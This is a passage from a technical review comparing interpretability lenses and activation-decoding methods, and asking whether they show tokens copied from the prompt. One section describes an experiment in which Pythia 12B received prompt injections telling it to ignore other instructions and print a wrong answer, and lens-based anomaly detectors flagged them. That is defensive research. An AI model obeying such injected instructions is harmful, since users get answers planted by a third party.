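Gupta and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions show that a tuned lens can also display prompt words the model won't output. They gave the models four worked examples followed by a new question. The valid options (the letters A to D in one task, "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task) rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and the model selected one of them in the later layers. When a state encodes that an answer comes next but not which one, the lens approximates the average final prediction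 for such states. That average is spread over all the options, so the lens also displays the ones the model later rejects.

An activation-patching experiment on Pythia 6.9B supports these readings without using the lens. Gupta and colleagues took the state at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer into a run on a question with lettered options. The model still answered with a letter when the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative", the labels from the sentiment task, when it came from a later one. This change occurred near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked only valid options at the top. The lens was therefore showing something that affects the output, although the experiment doesn't show whether the model copied the option words from its examples or produced them from its knowledge of such tasks.

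### Features that the lens barely uses

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction in the hidden state whose erasure changes the lens's output most. It then looks for the most influential direction at right angles to that one, and so on. The influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ is

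$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big],$$

where $r(h,v)$ replaces the component of $h$ along $v$ with its average over the dataset. Replacing it with zero could push the state outside its normal range and exaggerate the effect. Belrose and colleagues then erased the same directions inside the model and measured how far its final output changed.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the tuned lens's output and its influence on the model's output was 0.89. No direction strongly influenced the lens but only weakly influenced the model. If this also holds for the directions that carry copied tokens, a copied token that shows up strongly in the tuned lens probably influences the model's output too.

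Some directions had almost no influence on the lens, but erasing any of them changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be partly because Belrose and colleagues erased each direction at every position at once, which also disturbs what later positions retrieve through attention. The lens reads only one position and is trained only on the next token. In the running example, the model needs the identity of "Green" at the first mention to copy the word later, but the lens at that position only has to predict "called".

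The identity of a token yet to be copied could therefore be among the features that the model uses but that barely affect the lens's output. The experiment can't confirm this because its directions are unlabeled, so nobody knows which, if any, carry copied tokens. An influence of 0.002 bits is also very small. A correlation over all directions would stay high even if the lens missed the few that matter for copying.

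### Answers planted in the prompt

Another experiment by Belrose and colleagues comes closer to copying, although they designed it to detect attacks. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, each with and without a prompt injection that told the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. The injection succeeds if the model repeats that answer.

For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability that the tuned lens gave each answer option at every layer. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to these trajectories, using only normal prompts, then tested whether the detectors flagged the injected ones. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen injected prompt scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

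The table gives the results for one of the detectors, the local outlier factor. The baseline measures how far a middle-layer hidden state lies from those of normal prompts, without decoding any words.

| Task | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline without decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
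| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
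| SciQ (science) | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The choice of detector affects the gap between the lenses. With the other detector, an isolation forest, the logit lens scores between 0.78 and 0.95 on the first five tasks.

Belrose and colleagues observe that detection is nearly perfect where the attack drives accuracy well below chance. This fits the first four rows well. It fits SST-2 less well, because 49.1% is about chance on a two-option task, and it doesn't fit MC-TACO, where performance collapsed but detection stayed mediocre.

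On BoolQ, an accuracy of zero means that the model always ranked the wrong answer above the right one, and in this yes/no task the wrong answer was the one the injection named. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so its training favors preserving a planted answer that the model is about to output. The near-perfect detection is what we would expect if the lens does preserve such copies.

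However, the experiment doesn't measure copying, and it gives no echo rate because Belrose and colleagues didn't report how often the planted answer was the top token at any layer. The trajectories cover all layers, and the detectors may have relied on the last few, where the lenses differ least. The injected sentence could also have changed the trajectories in ways unrelated to copying. The baseline separates the prompts perfectly on six tasks without decoding any words, which shows how much the hidden states themselves differ.

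SciQ is the most relevant task for checking whether the tuned lens hides copies, because the model resisted the attack most often there. If the tuned lens hid planted answers that the model rejects, the logit lens might detect the injection better. It does on SciQ (0.70 versus 0.64 for the tuned lens), but on ARC-Easy, where the model also resisted some of the time, the tuned lens does better (0.73 versus 0.59 for the logit lens). A direct test would use only the prompts on which the model resisted and compare, at each layer, how each lens ranks the planted wrong answer and a wrong answer that the injection didn't name.

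### Words that later layers replace

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) chose the logit lens over the tuned lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, a study of whether Llama 2 passes through English when it processes other languages. When the 7-billion-parameter version translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens returns the English "flower" at middle layers and the Chinese word only near the final layer. They argue that training a lens would "optimize away" the English word they were looking for, because the tuned lens learns to map such middle-layer states to the final, non-English output.

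The averaging result supports Wendler and colleagues' argument only if the translator can extract the target language from the middle-layer state. The average final prediction is then the Chinese word, and "flower" disappears from the reading. If the translator can extract only the concept of a flower, the outcome depends on its training text. About 90% of Llama 2's training data was in English. On a similar mixture, the model would mostly complete that concept with "flower", so a lens trained on that mixture would still return the English word. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers do carry information about the target language, which makes their concern reasonable, but they offer that concern as a reason for choosing a method, not as a measured difference between lenses.

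"Do Llamas Work in English?" includes a pure copying task. The prompt gives several words, each repeated once, then a final word for the model to repeat. For German, French and Russian, the logit lens tends to return the English equivalent at earlier layers and the prompt word at later ones, though less clearly than in translation. In Chinese, where all the test words are single tokens, the probability of the copied word rises together with that of the English word or before it. Counting how often the logit lens returns prompt words would therefore miss some of this copying at middle layers, when the decoded word is an English translation that isn't in the prompt. A tuned lens would probably return the prompt word earlier, since the model goes on to output that word. In this task, training toward the output may reveal the copied word and hide the intermediate English one.

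The logit lens also can't detect parts of a state at right angles to the output vectors. Wendler and colleagues measured how much of a state affects the token scores. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, their measure stays at around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rises to about 30%.

Letter counting is a more extreme case, in which a correct answer fails to reach the output. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked several open models to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected by chance. Yet linear classifiers recovered the right count from the state at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

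Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track how much more probability the model gave its wrong answer than the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which almost always answers "1", the final layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward network by another 8. The previous layer's feed-forward network added about 4. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 percentage points, came from the last feed-forward network.

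These figures probably overstate how much the last layers suppress a correct answer. Datta and colleagues computed them only for prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap has to favour the wrong answer by the end. The gap also widens when the wrong answer gains probability, even if the correct one loses none. Activation patching gives some independent evidence of suppression. Datta and colleagues ran Qwen on an altered prompt and inserted the output that one of its late attention heads had produced on the original prompt. This moved the model further from the correct answer, by 10 to 15% on their scale.

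Datta and colleagues did not use a tuned lens, and the suppressed item in their case is a count the model computed rather than a word copied from the prompt. But the case shows how a tuned lens could fail. If someone trained its translators on Qwen's responses to these prompts, the average final prediction would be "1" almost regardless of the true count. The lens would then return "1" at every layer, including those where a classifier can recover the correct number. Web text rarely includes letter counting, so translators trained on it might leave the correct number visible. A copied word that the last layers override should behave the same way.

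### Is removing the token a fault?

Defenders of the tuned lens can reply that it works as intended. Belrose and colleagues call its readings latent predictions, and the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software package describes the translator as a replacement for the model's last layers. If the question is what the model would predict from its state at layer 12, removing token identity that doesn't help predict the next word is correct.

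A classifier trained on true labels can learn to work out a fact that the model itself never derives. Belrose and colleagues instead train the tuned lens's translator to match the model's own output distribution, so training doesn't reward it for working out more than the model does. This also makes a strong context echo in a tuned lens more credible, because training rewards the lens for displaying a prompt word only if the word helps to predict the model's output.

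Whether a trained lens hides copying depends heavily on its training target. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained a lens to reproduce the final hidden state with the smallest squared error, the same objective as in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' baseline. Correct task answers were hardest to read at the layers where this lens made its largest corrections. The paper attributes this to squared error, which rewards the lens for reproducing the directions that vary most. Those directions carry mainly syntax and position, so the weaker signal for the answer is lost. Evidence that a least-squares lens hides a copied token therefore doesn't count against Belrose and colleagues' lens, which has a different training target.

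The defence works for predictions, but it doesn't justify using the tuned lens to list what a state contains. nostalgebraist had already warned in *interpreting GPT* that even the logit lens shows only some of the information in a model's activations. Content matters more than prediction in *LatentLens*, which examined language models that receive images as sequences of vectors and counted how many of these vectors decode to interpretable words. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one combination of language model and image encoder and did worse for the other three. This may be because the model's output at an image position need not name what is in the image, so a lens trained to match that output need not name it either.

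## Does a lens fitted to later words, not only the next one, show fewer echoes?

The Jacobian lens can remove some of the echoes that the logit lens shows, but it may also add new ones, because it includes effects on later text, where words repeat. Gurnee and colleagues didn't count echoes with any lens, so the evidence comes from how they built the Jacobian lens and from experiments they designed for other purposes.

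### From a small change to a list of words

A small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final-layer state at $t$. It also changes the final-layer states at later positions, because attention heads there can read from position $t$. The derivative $\partial h_{\text{final},t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ is a matrix that gives the effect on one such position $t'$. Each entry is the change in one dimension of the final state per unit change in one dimension of the original state.

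*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this matrix over all starting positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward, and a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from a mixture that resembles pretraining data:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The lens multiplies a hidden state by this matrix and decodes the result with the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

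$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Averaging over many texts keeps what a state would generally make the model say and discards what is specific to one text. Most of the experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For this model, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. They give depth as a percentage of the model's layers.

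The Jacobian lens estimates which words the model would become more likely to output, now or later, if the state contained slightly more of some component. The tuned lens instead captures which predictions usually accompany a state. On a prompt where the model must infer "Mars" before answering "red", the Jacobian lens returns "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens returns "red" from 38% depth onward. The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red", but it returns uninterpretable fragments before 58% depth.

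### The logit lens is one term of the Jacobian lens

The published pseudocode adds up the effects on all later positions before it averages over $t$. Up to a constant factor, the matrix therefore splits into three parts:

$$J_\ell \;\propto\; I + R_\ell + C_\ell.$$

The identity matrix $I$ appears because the residual stream carries each state forward while later layers add to it. $R_\ell$ is the average response of those layers at the same position, and $C_\ell$ is the total effect on later positions. Before normalisation, the score of a token $v$ with output vector $u_v$ is proportional to

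$$u_v \cdot h_\ell \;+\; u_v \cdot R_\ell h_\ell \;+\; u_v \cdot C_\ell h_\ell.$$

The term $u_v \cdot h_\ell$ is the logit-lens score, so any echo in the logit lens carries over to this sum unless the other two terms cancel or outweigh it.

Whether $R_\ell$ cancels an echo depends on how the later layers erase the token. Suppose the state at "France" contains 3 units of "France". If a later layer subtracts however much is there, one extra unit in the state leads to one extra unit of erasure. $R_\ell$ then contributes −1 along that direction, and the echo disappears. But if a neuron switches on at the word "France" and always subtracts 3 units, a slightly larger amount of "France" doesn't change what is subtracted. The derivative therefore doesn't reflect the erasure, and the echo survives. The tuned lens can learn either kind of erasure from examples, to the extent that an affine map can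 express it.

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues found that its token directions there are nearly at right angles to the logit lens's, so the other two terms must outweigh the identity. Yet they describe the state at the first layer as containing little more than the current token. A lack of echoes at these depths therefore reflects the lens more than the model. From about 38% to 58% depth, the average cosine similarity between the two lenses' token directions rises from near zero to about 0.7, and it approaches 1 in the last few layers.

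The tuned lens hides the current token at early layers in a different way. Its matrix is almost the identity there, and without its constant vector, its readings are nearly the same as the logit lens's. So the constant vector must be raising other tokens above the ones the logit lens would show.

### Repeated words may produce echoes

In "Mr Green called. Please ring Mr", the tuned lens at "Green" is fitted only to predict the next word, "called". The Jacobian lens also accounts for the effect on the prediction at the final "Mr", where an induction head copies "Green" from the earlier position. Slightly strengthening "Green" in the earlier state makes the model more likely to predict "Green" after the final "Mr", so the derivative reflects the copying.

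If attention heads copy many different words in the same way, averaging over texts produces a general rule that a state encoding the current word makes that word more likely later. The lens will then tend to return "Green" at that word's position in "Mr Green called and left", even though the model never repeats the name.

Even rare copying could have a noticeable effect, so it is worth checking. In a text of 128 tokens, an average of 63.5 positions follow each token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit of "Green" raises the later score of "Green" by 0.5 wherever a head copies it, and that a head copies it at one later position in 50. The total is then about 0.6, compared with 1 from the identity matrix.

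Sonnet 4.5 has attention heads that could do this. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best carry the lens's token directions from one position to another without mixing them up. When they set these heads' outputs to zero, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they removed the same number of random heads. The words these heads carry don't have to come from the prompt, but the result shows that the lens's readings depend partly on copying between positions.

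Such an echo is genuine if an induction head later retrieves "Green" in that prompt. The lens has then correctly shown a token the model goes on to use, which the tuned lens would probably miss at that position. If nothing retrieves "Green", the echo is an artifact of averaging over texts in which the model did retrieve such a token.

The paper describes no control for repeated words. It does test several versions of the lens:

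- A self-only version counts only the effect at the same position, which removes $C_\ell$ and with it any echo from later repetition.
- A future-only version counts only later positions, so it should show such echoes most clearly.
- A version with fixed attention patterns still lets heads copy words, so it wouldn't remove these echoes.

Comparing how often the self-only and future-only versions return the current token would measure the effect of repetition. Gurnee and colleagues compared the versions only on how well they recover unstated words and how strongly their directions influence the output, and report similar results for all of them. A review that Anthropic invited, however, interprets the same comparison as showing that a lens limited to the same position does only slightly better than the logit lens. If so, removing $C_\ell$ to avoid echoes would also remove most of the lens's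 advantage.

Another control could leave out positions $t'$ where the next word has already occurred in the text. This would reduce the effect of repetition but might not eliminate it, because a head can raise the score of an earlier word even where a different word comes next.

### Evidence that the readings are more than echoes

Gurnee and colleagues describe the decoded words as "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token". The word "pure" allows for readings that contain some echoes.

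Their main comparison of the three lenses uses six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they chose a word, such as "Mars", that the model should work out on the way to its answer. The word is neither in the prompt nor the model's next token. They checked whether the word appeared among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, for a range of $k$.

The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, but larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and typos. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the association and rhyme prompts, where the next token is a full stop or a line break.

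This is good evidence that the readings contain more than prompt words, but it doesn't measure echoes, because a list of nine prompt words and "Mars" would count as a success at $k = 10$.

The other half of the claim has direct support. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens agrees less with the model's next-token distribution than the other two lenses do, even the logit lens. All three converge on the next token in the last few layers.

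The unstated words also influence the answer. On 50 two-step factual questions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the intermediate word's direction for an alternative word's direction, such as "ant" for "spider" when the question asks for a number of legs. Sonnet 4.5 switched to the answer that fits the alternative in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

### Prompt words that the lens does return

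The lens also returns words from the prompt. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two country names' embeddings. When the blend was almost entirely one country, that country's name appeared in the lens at the blend's position after a few layers. The same result for an ordinary, unblended name is a current-token echo.

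Some of these echoes are clearly genuine. In prompts such as "The capital of France is", the researchers swapped the lens's direction for "France" with the one for another country, such as China. The model's top answer changed to fit the new country in 42 of 48 trials. The same procedure with number words changed none of 48 answers at normal strength. The model may represent small numbers in a form that the lens's directions don't capture.

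The prompt "(4+17)\*2+7=" shows that a decoder can display an echo whose direction has little effect on the answer and miss a token whose direction has a large effect. When Gurnee and colleagues broke Sonnet 4.5's states down into a few of the lens's directions, "seventeen" appeared but 7 did not. Swapping the direction for 17 hardly changed the answer, while swapping the one for 7 made the corresponding wrong answer much more likely. The swaps covered only the upper half of the layers, so the model may have used the direction for 17 earlier.

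An experiment with word lists comes closest to measuring an echo rate. The model read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers counted how many of the words read so far were in the lens's top 25. With unrelated words, about six appeared in the top 25 at one or more middle or later layers, but only one or two did at the layer 79% of the way through the model. Earlier list words therefore took up about 4 to 8% of the top 25 at that layer. That percentage excludes commas and other prompt tokens, and it isn't corrected for chance matches.

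Matching tokens can be misleading when a prompt lists related words. After the single word "shark", the lens returned "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within the first few items of a list from one category, it returned nearly all 80 words, including those the model hadn't read yet. Many apparent echoes in such a list would therefore reflect the category rather than the copying of individual words.

Context echoes also depend on what the prompt asks for. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy an unrelated sentence after a prompt that mentioned a concept. On most trials, the concept reached the top rank at some layer and position in the copied sentence. Compared with just mentioning the concept, telling the model to concentrate on it raised this rate modestly, while telling the model it was irrelevant lowered the rate substantially.

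In another experiment, the prompt named two strategies, repeating the previous choice or switching, and gave a reason to prefer one. At the end of the prompt, only words for the preferred strategy were strongly present in the model's intermediate layers. Swapping the strategies' directions between prompts reversed the model's choice, so this context echo reflected information the model used to choose.

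Post-training can change the readings too. In a message about taking Tylenol, the base model's reading at "is" in "all my pain is gone" included "pain". The post-trained model's reading instead contained judgements such as "safe" or "dangerous", depending on the dose. This is a single example, but it suggests that echo rates from a base model may not apply to its chat version.

### Tests on Gemma, Qwen and GPT-2

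Independent tests on open models give mixed results, and none measures echoes. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies the Jacobian lens to Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4b with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lens returns "spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. This is a single prompt, so it provides little evidence of how reliable the method is.

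The invited review included a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer found the evidence for stored intermediate steps convincing overall but expected the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which is evidence that the intermediate word's direction doesn't simply contain the answer. This result was less clear on Qwen, where the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

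In an informal replication on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The replication measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 held-out prompts. The Jacobian lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the Jacobian lens reportedly did better at one of 23 layers, but the ranks given for that layer are nearly equal, at 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens.

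This score doesn't contradict the original paper, which also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting the next token. A second test is more of a problem because it covered the next five tokens, which is closer to what the lens is for. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at each of the five positions, by 8 to 9 nats (1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). But the lens averages over many contexts and up to 127 later positions, so it isn't designed to predict the next five tokens of a particular text.

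Word frequency affected the ranks but not which lens did better. The model's final step adds the same bonus to a token's score in both lenses, and this bonus is larger for frequent tokens (a correlation of 0.66 with log frequency). Removing it worsened the median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens, which still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

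Token frequency did produce one false success. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian matrix's entries, the lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But it returned only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all generic filler such as commas. Token frequency could also distort an echo count, since most prompts contain commas and a comma returned as filler could be counted as an echo.

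A simple coding error is unlikely to explain the failure. Replacing the Jacobian matrix with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched direct numerical estimates. Too little data is also an unlikely cause, because the replication gave nearly the same result with 30 texts as with 150, and Gurnee and colleagues found in their own tests that 10 texts were enough to beat the other lenses.

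The choice of positions mattered more. In GPT-2, leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, though the lens still did worse in the comparison. On Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first several positions made no meaningful difference. A few unusual positions may therefore distort the average much more in GPT-2.

Model size remains a possible explanation. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they don't know whether smaller ones have the same structure. The two GPT-2 models are too similar in size to settle this, and their results don't show a clear trend. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens's deficit grew from 5.0 nats at the next token to 7.3 at the fifth, but stayed below the 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small.

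GPT-2 is also a poor choice for testing whether the Jacobian lens reduces echoes, because the logit lens rarely returns the input token there. OPT 125M would be better, because such echoes are common in it and it is about the same size as GPT-2 small.

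## Does decoding in a fresh context remove copied tokens or add new ones?

A fresh context removes one source of copied tokens and adds another. After a researcher moves a hidden state into a different prompt, the model can no longer copy words directly from the source prompt. But the state still carries any tokens it already encodes, and the model may output words from the new prompt instead. Patchscopes decode this way, running the model's remaining layers instead of skipping or approximating them.

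### From source state to output

To read the state at the final "Mr" of "Mr Green called. Please ring Mr", a researcher could use the token-identity prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" as follows:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the state at the final "Mr" after, say, layer 12.
2. Run the same model on the target prompt up to layer 12.
3. Replace the state at the question mark with the saved one.
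4. Run the remaining layers and take the next-token prediction at the question mark as the reading.

If $\tilde F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds at the question mark during step 4, the decoded scores are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \tilde F_k\Big]\, W_U .$$

The model's real output contains the updates $F_k$ from the source run instead.

If a feed-forward network normally erases a leftover "Mr", it will probably do so in the target run too, because its input comes only from its own position. In that case, the Patchscope won't show the "Mr" that the logit lens shows. Attention heads behave differently in the target run because the other positions now hold "cat", "135" and "hello". Suppose the induction head that copies "Green" is in layer 15. A state from layer 12 contains "Mr" but not yet "Green", and the head can't copy "Green" in the target run because the target prompt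 has no earlier "Mr" to match. A state from layer 16 already contains "Green" because the head has already run.

Decoding "Green" in a fresh context is therefore good evidence that the copying happened at or before the decoded layer. The tuned lens gives weaker evidence because it may have learned to anticipate the copy. Even with a fresh context, the researcher should choose a name that the model wouldn't guess after "Mr", because the later layers can add words from their weights, a limit that Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge.

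### Why a prompt for repetition can return the next token

At early layers, a state still resembles the model's representation of an ordinary input token. Inserting it at the question mark should therefore have much the same effect as ending the prompt with "Mr". The model should then follow the examples and output "Mr" again, echoing the current token.

Two researchers could both report using the token-identity prompt and still get very different numbers of current-token echoes, because the prompt's exact format matters. In "hello → hello", an arrow follows the first "hello", so a model that continues the pattern should output an arrow at the patched position and "Mr" only after that. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses a version without arrows, "[A] [A]; [B] [B]; ...; [?]", where the repeated token comes immediately.

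At late layers, the state mostly encodes the upcoming token in directions that the unembedding reads, and few layers remain to change it. The upcoming token therefore reaches the output even though the prompt's examples show repetition. At middle layers, the examples may lead the model to output whichever token the state encodes most strongly, current or next. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) reports the same overall pattern, with readings mainly reflecting the current token in early layers and increasingly the next token in later ones. So a fresh context doesn't remove echoes of the current token at early layers, and the token-identity prompt makes them more likely.

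Decoding in a fresh context can add a copied token when the model repeats the arrow from the token-identity prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic. One was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The researchers subtracted the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's, averaged the differences over unrelated web texts, and inserted the result into a token-identity prompt. The top token, with a probability of 0.953, was an arrow, almost certainly copied from that prompt. "Cat" came fifth, so a researcher who recorded only the top token would have missed it.

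### How well the readings match the final prediction

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the token-identity prompt on LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, Pythia 12B and GPT-J 6B. They drew 12,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and cut each at a random length. They used 10,000 to fit the affine maps of their tuned-lens baseline and 2,000 for evaluation. At each layer, they measured how often a decoder's top token matched that of the model's final output (precision@1). They also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the final output gives to the decoder's top token.

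From layer 10 upward, the token-identity Patchscope beat both the logit lens and the tuned-lens baseline on all four models. The gain reached 98%, presumably in relative terms, at layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, all the methods did worse, with the Patchscope about as good as the logit lens and the tuned-lens baseline slightly better than both. That baseline is the least-squares version described earlier, so the result doesn't show that a Patchscope would beat the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues.

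Part of the advantage may come from running the remaining layers. To see how much the examples contribute, Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced them with padding tokens on LLaMA2, leaving one ordinary token at the end, at the same position as in the source prompt. This version still ran every remaining layer but was less effective overall than the prompt with examples, so the examples seem to help. But the experiment doesn't show that repetition is the reason, because padding is unusual input. Ordinary text that repeats nothing would be a better control.

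The choice of examples mattered less. Five random sets of example tokens, of different lengths, gave similar accuracy on LLaMA2, especially in the upper layers. If example tokens had often displaced the right answer in those layers, accuracy would probably have varied more between sets.

### Why this score cannot count echoes

Like the next-token scores in *Darkness Visible*, precision@1 gives all wrong answers the same score. A decoder that misses the final prediction scores the same whether it returns the current token, the word "the", or "hello" from the target prompt.

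Surprisal ranks wrong answers by how probable the model considers them as the next token, regardless of where they came from. A model usually gives the current token a very low probability of coming next and gives "the" a moderate one, so a decoder that returns "the" scores better than one that returns the current token. This may help explain why the tuned-lens baseline has a small lead in the first ten layers, where a trained map can extract little from the state and probably returns frequent words instead.

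Ghandeharioun and colleagues plausibly attribute the low scores in early layers to the model still gathering context. But a working token-identity prompt would also produce low scores there, because the evaluation counts a correct reading of "Mr" as an error. To tell echoes from other errors, a researcher would have to compare each decoded token with the current token, the rest of the source prompt, the target prompt and the final output.

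Khandelwal and Pavlick's experiment is closer to what is needed because it tracks several specified words. They gave Llama 3 3B two-step tasks, such as finding the antonym of "bogus" ("authentic") and translating that into Spanish ("auténtico"). When the model answered correctly, the logit lens tended to show the query word peaking first (a prompt echo), then the intermediate word, then the answer.

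Khandelwal and Pavlick then repeated the analysis with a Patchscope, using the token-identity prompt, and found broadly similar patterns. In tasks where the logit lens had shown the intermediate word, that word's signal again rose with or before the answer's. With the logit lens, the intermediate word was harder to detect in tasks where a fixed shift in embedding space leads from the query to the answer ($r^2$ = 0.65 across tasks). This relationship was weaker with the Patchscope ($r^2$ = 0.30). They suggest that intermediate words may line up better with the directions that the logit lens reads, and they note that the token-identity prompt was made for next-token prediction. A fresh context is therefore not always better for finding intermediate steps.

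### Describing an entity instead of repeating it

The target prompt also determines whether an echo appears as a repeated word. For their entity-description test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", then describes Samsung and ends with an "x". They replaced the state at "x" with the state at the last token of an entity's name and let the model continue.

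Vicuna 13B's continuation for "Diana, Princess of Wales" was "Country in the United Kingdom" at layers 1 and 2 and "Country in Europe" at layer 3. At layers 4 and 5, it described a title held by queens and princesses. At layer 6, it began with "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997)" and then described her marriage to Prince Charles.

In the first three layers, the model describes Wales, the token at the position being read, as a "country in Europe". Counting matching words would miss that the current token still dominates the output, because the description shares no words with the source prompt. The decoding prompt leads the model to describe the token instead of repeating it.

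At layer 6, the output repeats the whole source prompt. The model no longer had access to that prompt, so the state at "Wales" must have contained enough to identify Diana. It need not have contained her name as a copied token, because if it encoded only "Princess of Wales", the later layers might have supplied the name of the title's most famous holder.

Other examples show the model completing the last token rather than describing it. For "Will Smith", decoding the first layer gave "sonian", followed by a description of a national museum in Washington, because the state at "Smith" did not yet include "Will". By layer 3, the description was of an American actor and rapper. The later layers added the knowledge about the museum to an incomplete name, so it was neither copied from the prompt nor stored in the state.

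Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran this test on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a set of factual questions. They compared the generated descriptions with Wikipedia's short descriptions using RougeL, a measure of shared word sequences. For the Vicuna models, the scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Moving states from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna into the 13-billion-parameter one generally raised the scores, but this gain is hard to interpret because a larger model can write a better description from the same name. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a related concern about decoders that describe activations in sentences, because a model can pass some of their tests using only the source text.

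### How the placeholder gets back in

The fall after layer 5 may come from the placeholder "x". A Patchscope overwrites the placeholder's state at only one layer, so the states below that layer still come from "x". When the model generates its next token, the attention heads at the new position can read "x" from the placeholder's position in the lower layers and the inserted state in the upper layers.

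The later the layer at which the researcher inserts a state, the larger the share of layers that read the original placeholder "x". In Vicuna 13B, which has 40 layers, the heads in only one layer read it if the insertion comes after layer 1, compared with ten layers if it comes after layer 10.

Contamination doesn't affect the first output token if the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, as in the next-token test described above, because the model computes that output from the inserted state itself. It can affect the first output token in a prompt like "The capital of x is", where the model makes its prediction at "is" and the attention heads there can read both the original and the inserted state at the placeholder's position. It can also affect the token-identity prompt if a researcher lets the model generate the arrow and then reads the token after it.

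The appendix examples from Vicuna 13B fit this explanation. The descriptions of Paris Hilton change to descriptions of a placeholder from layer 7. The descriptions of Dwayne Johnson also change at layer 7, first to "Abbreviation for the United States" and then to a variable that could stand for anything. The descriptions of James Bond change only at layer 10, to a variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series. This output combines the source prompt with the target prompt, so labeling the whole output as either "echo" or "contamination" would miss part of what happened. "Queen Victoria" still gave a correct description at layer 10, so depth alone doesn't decide the outcome.

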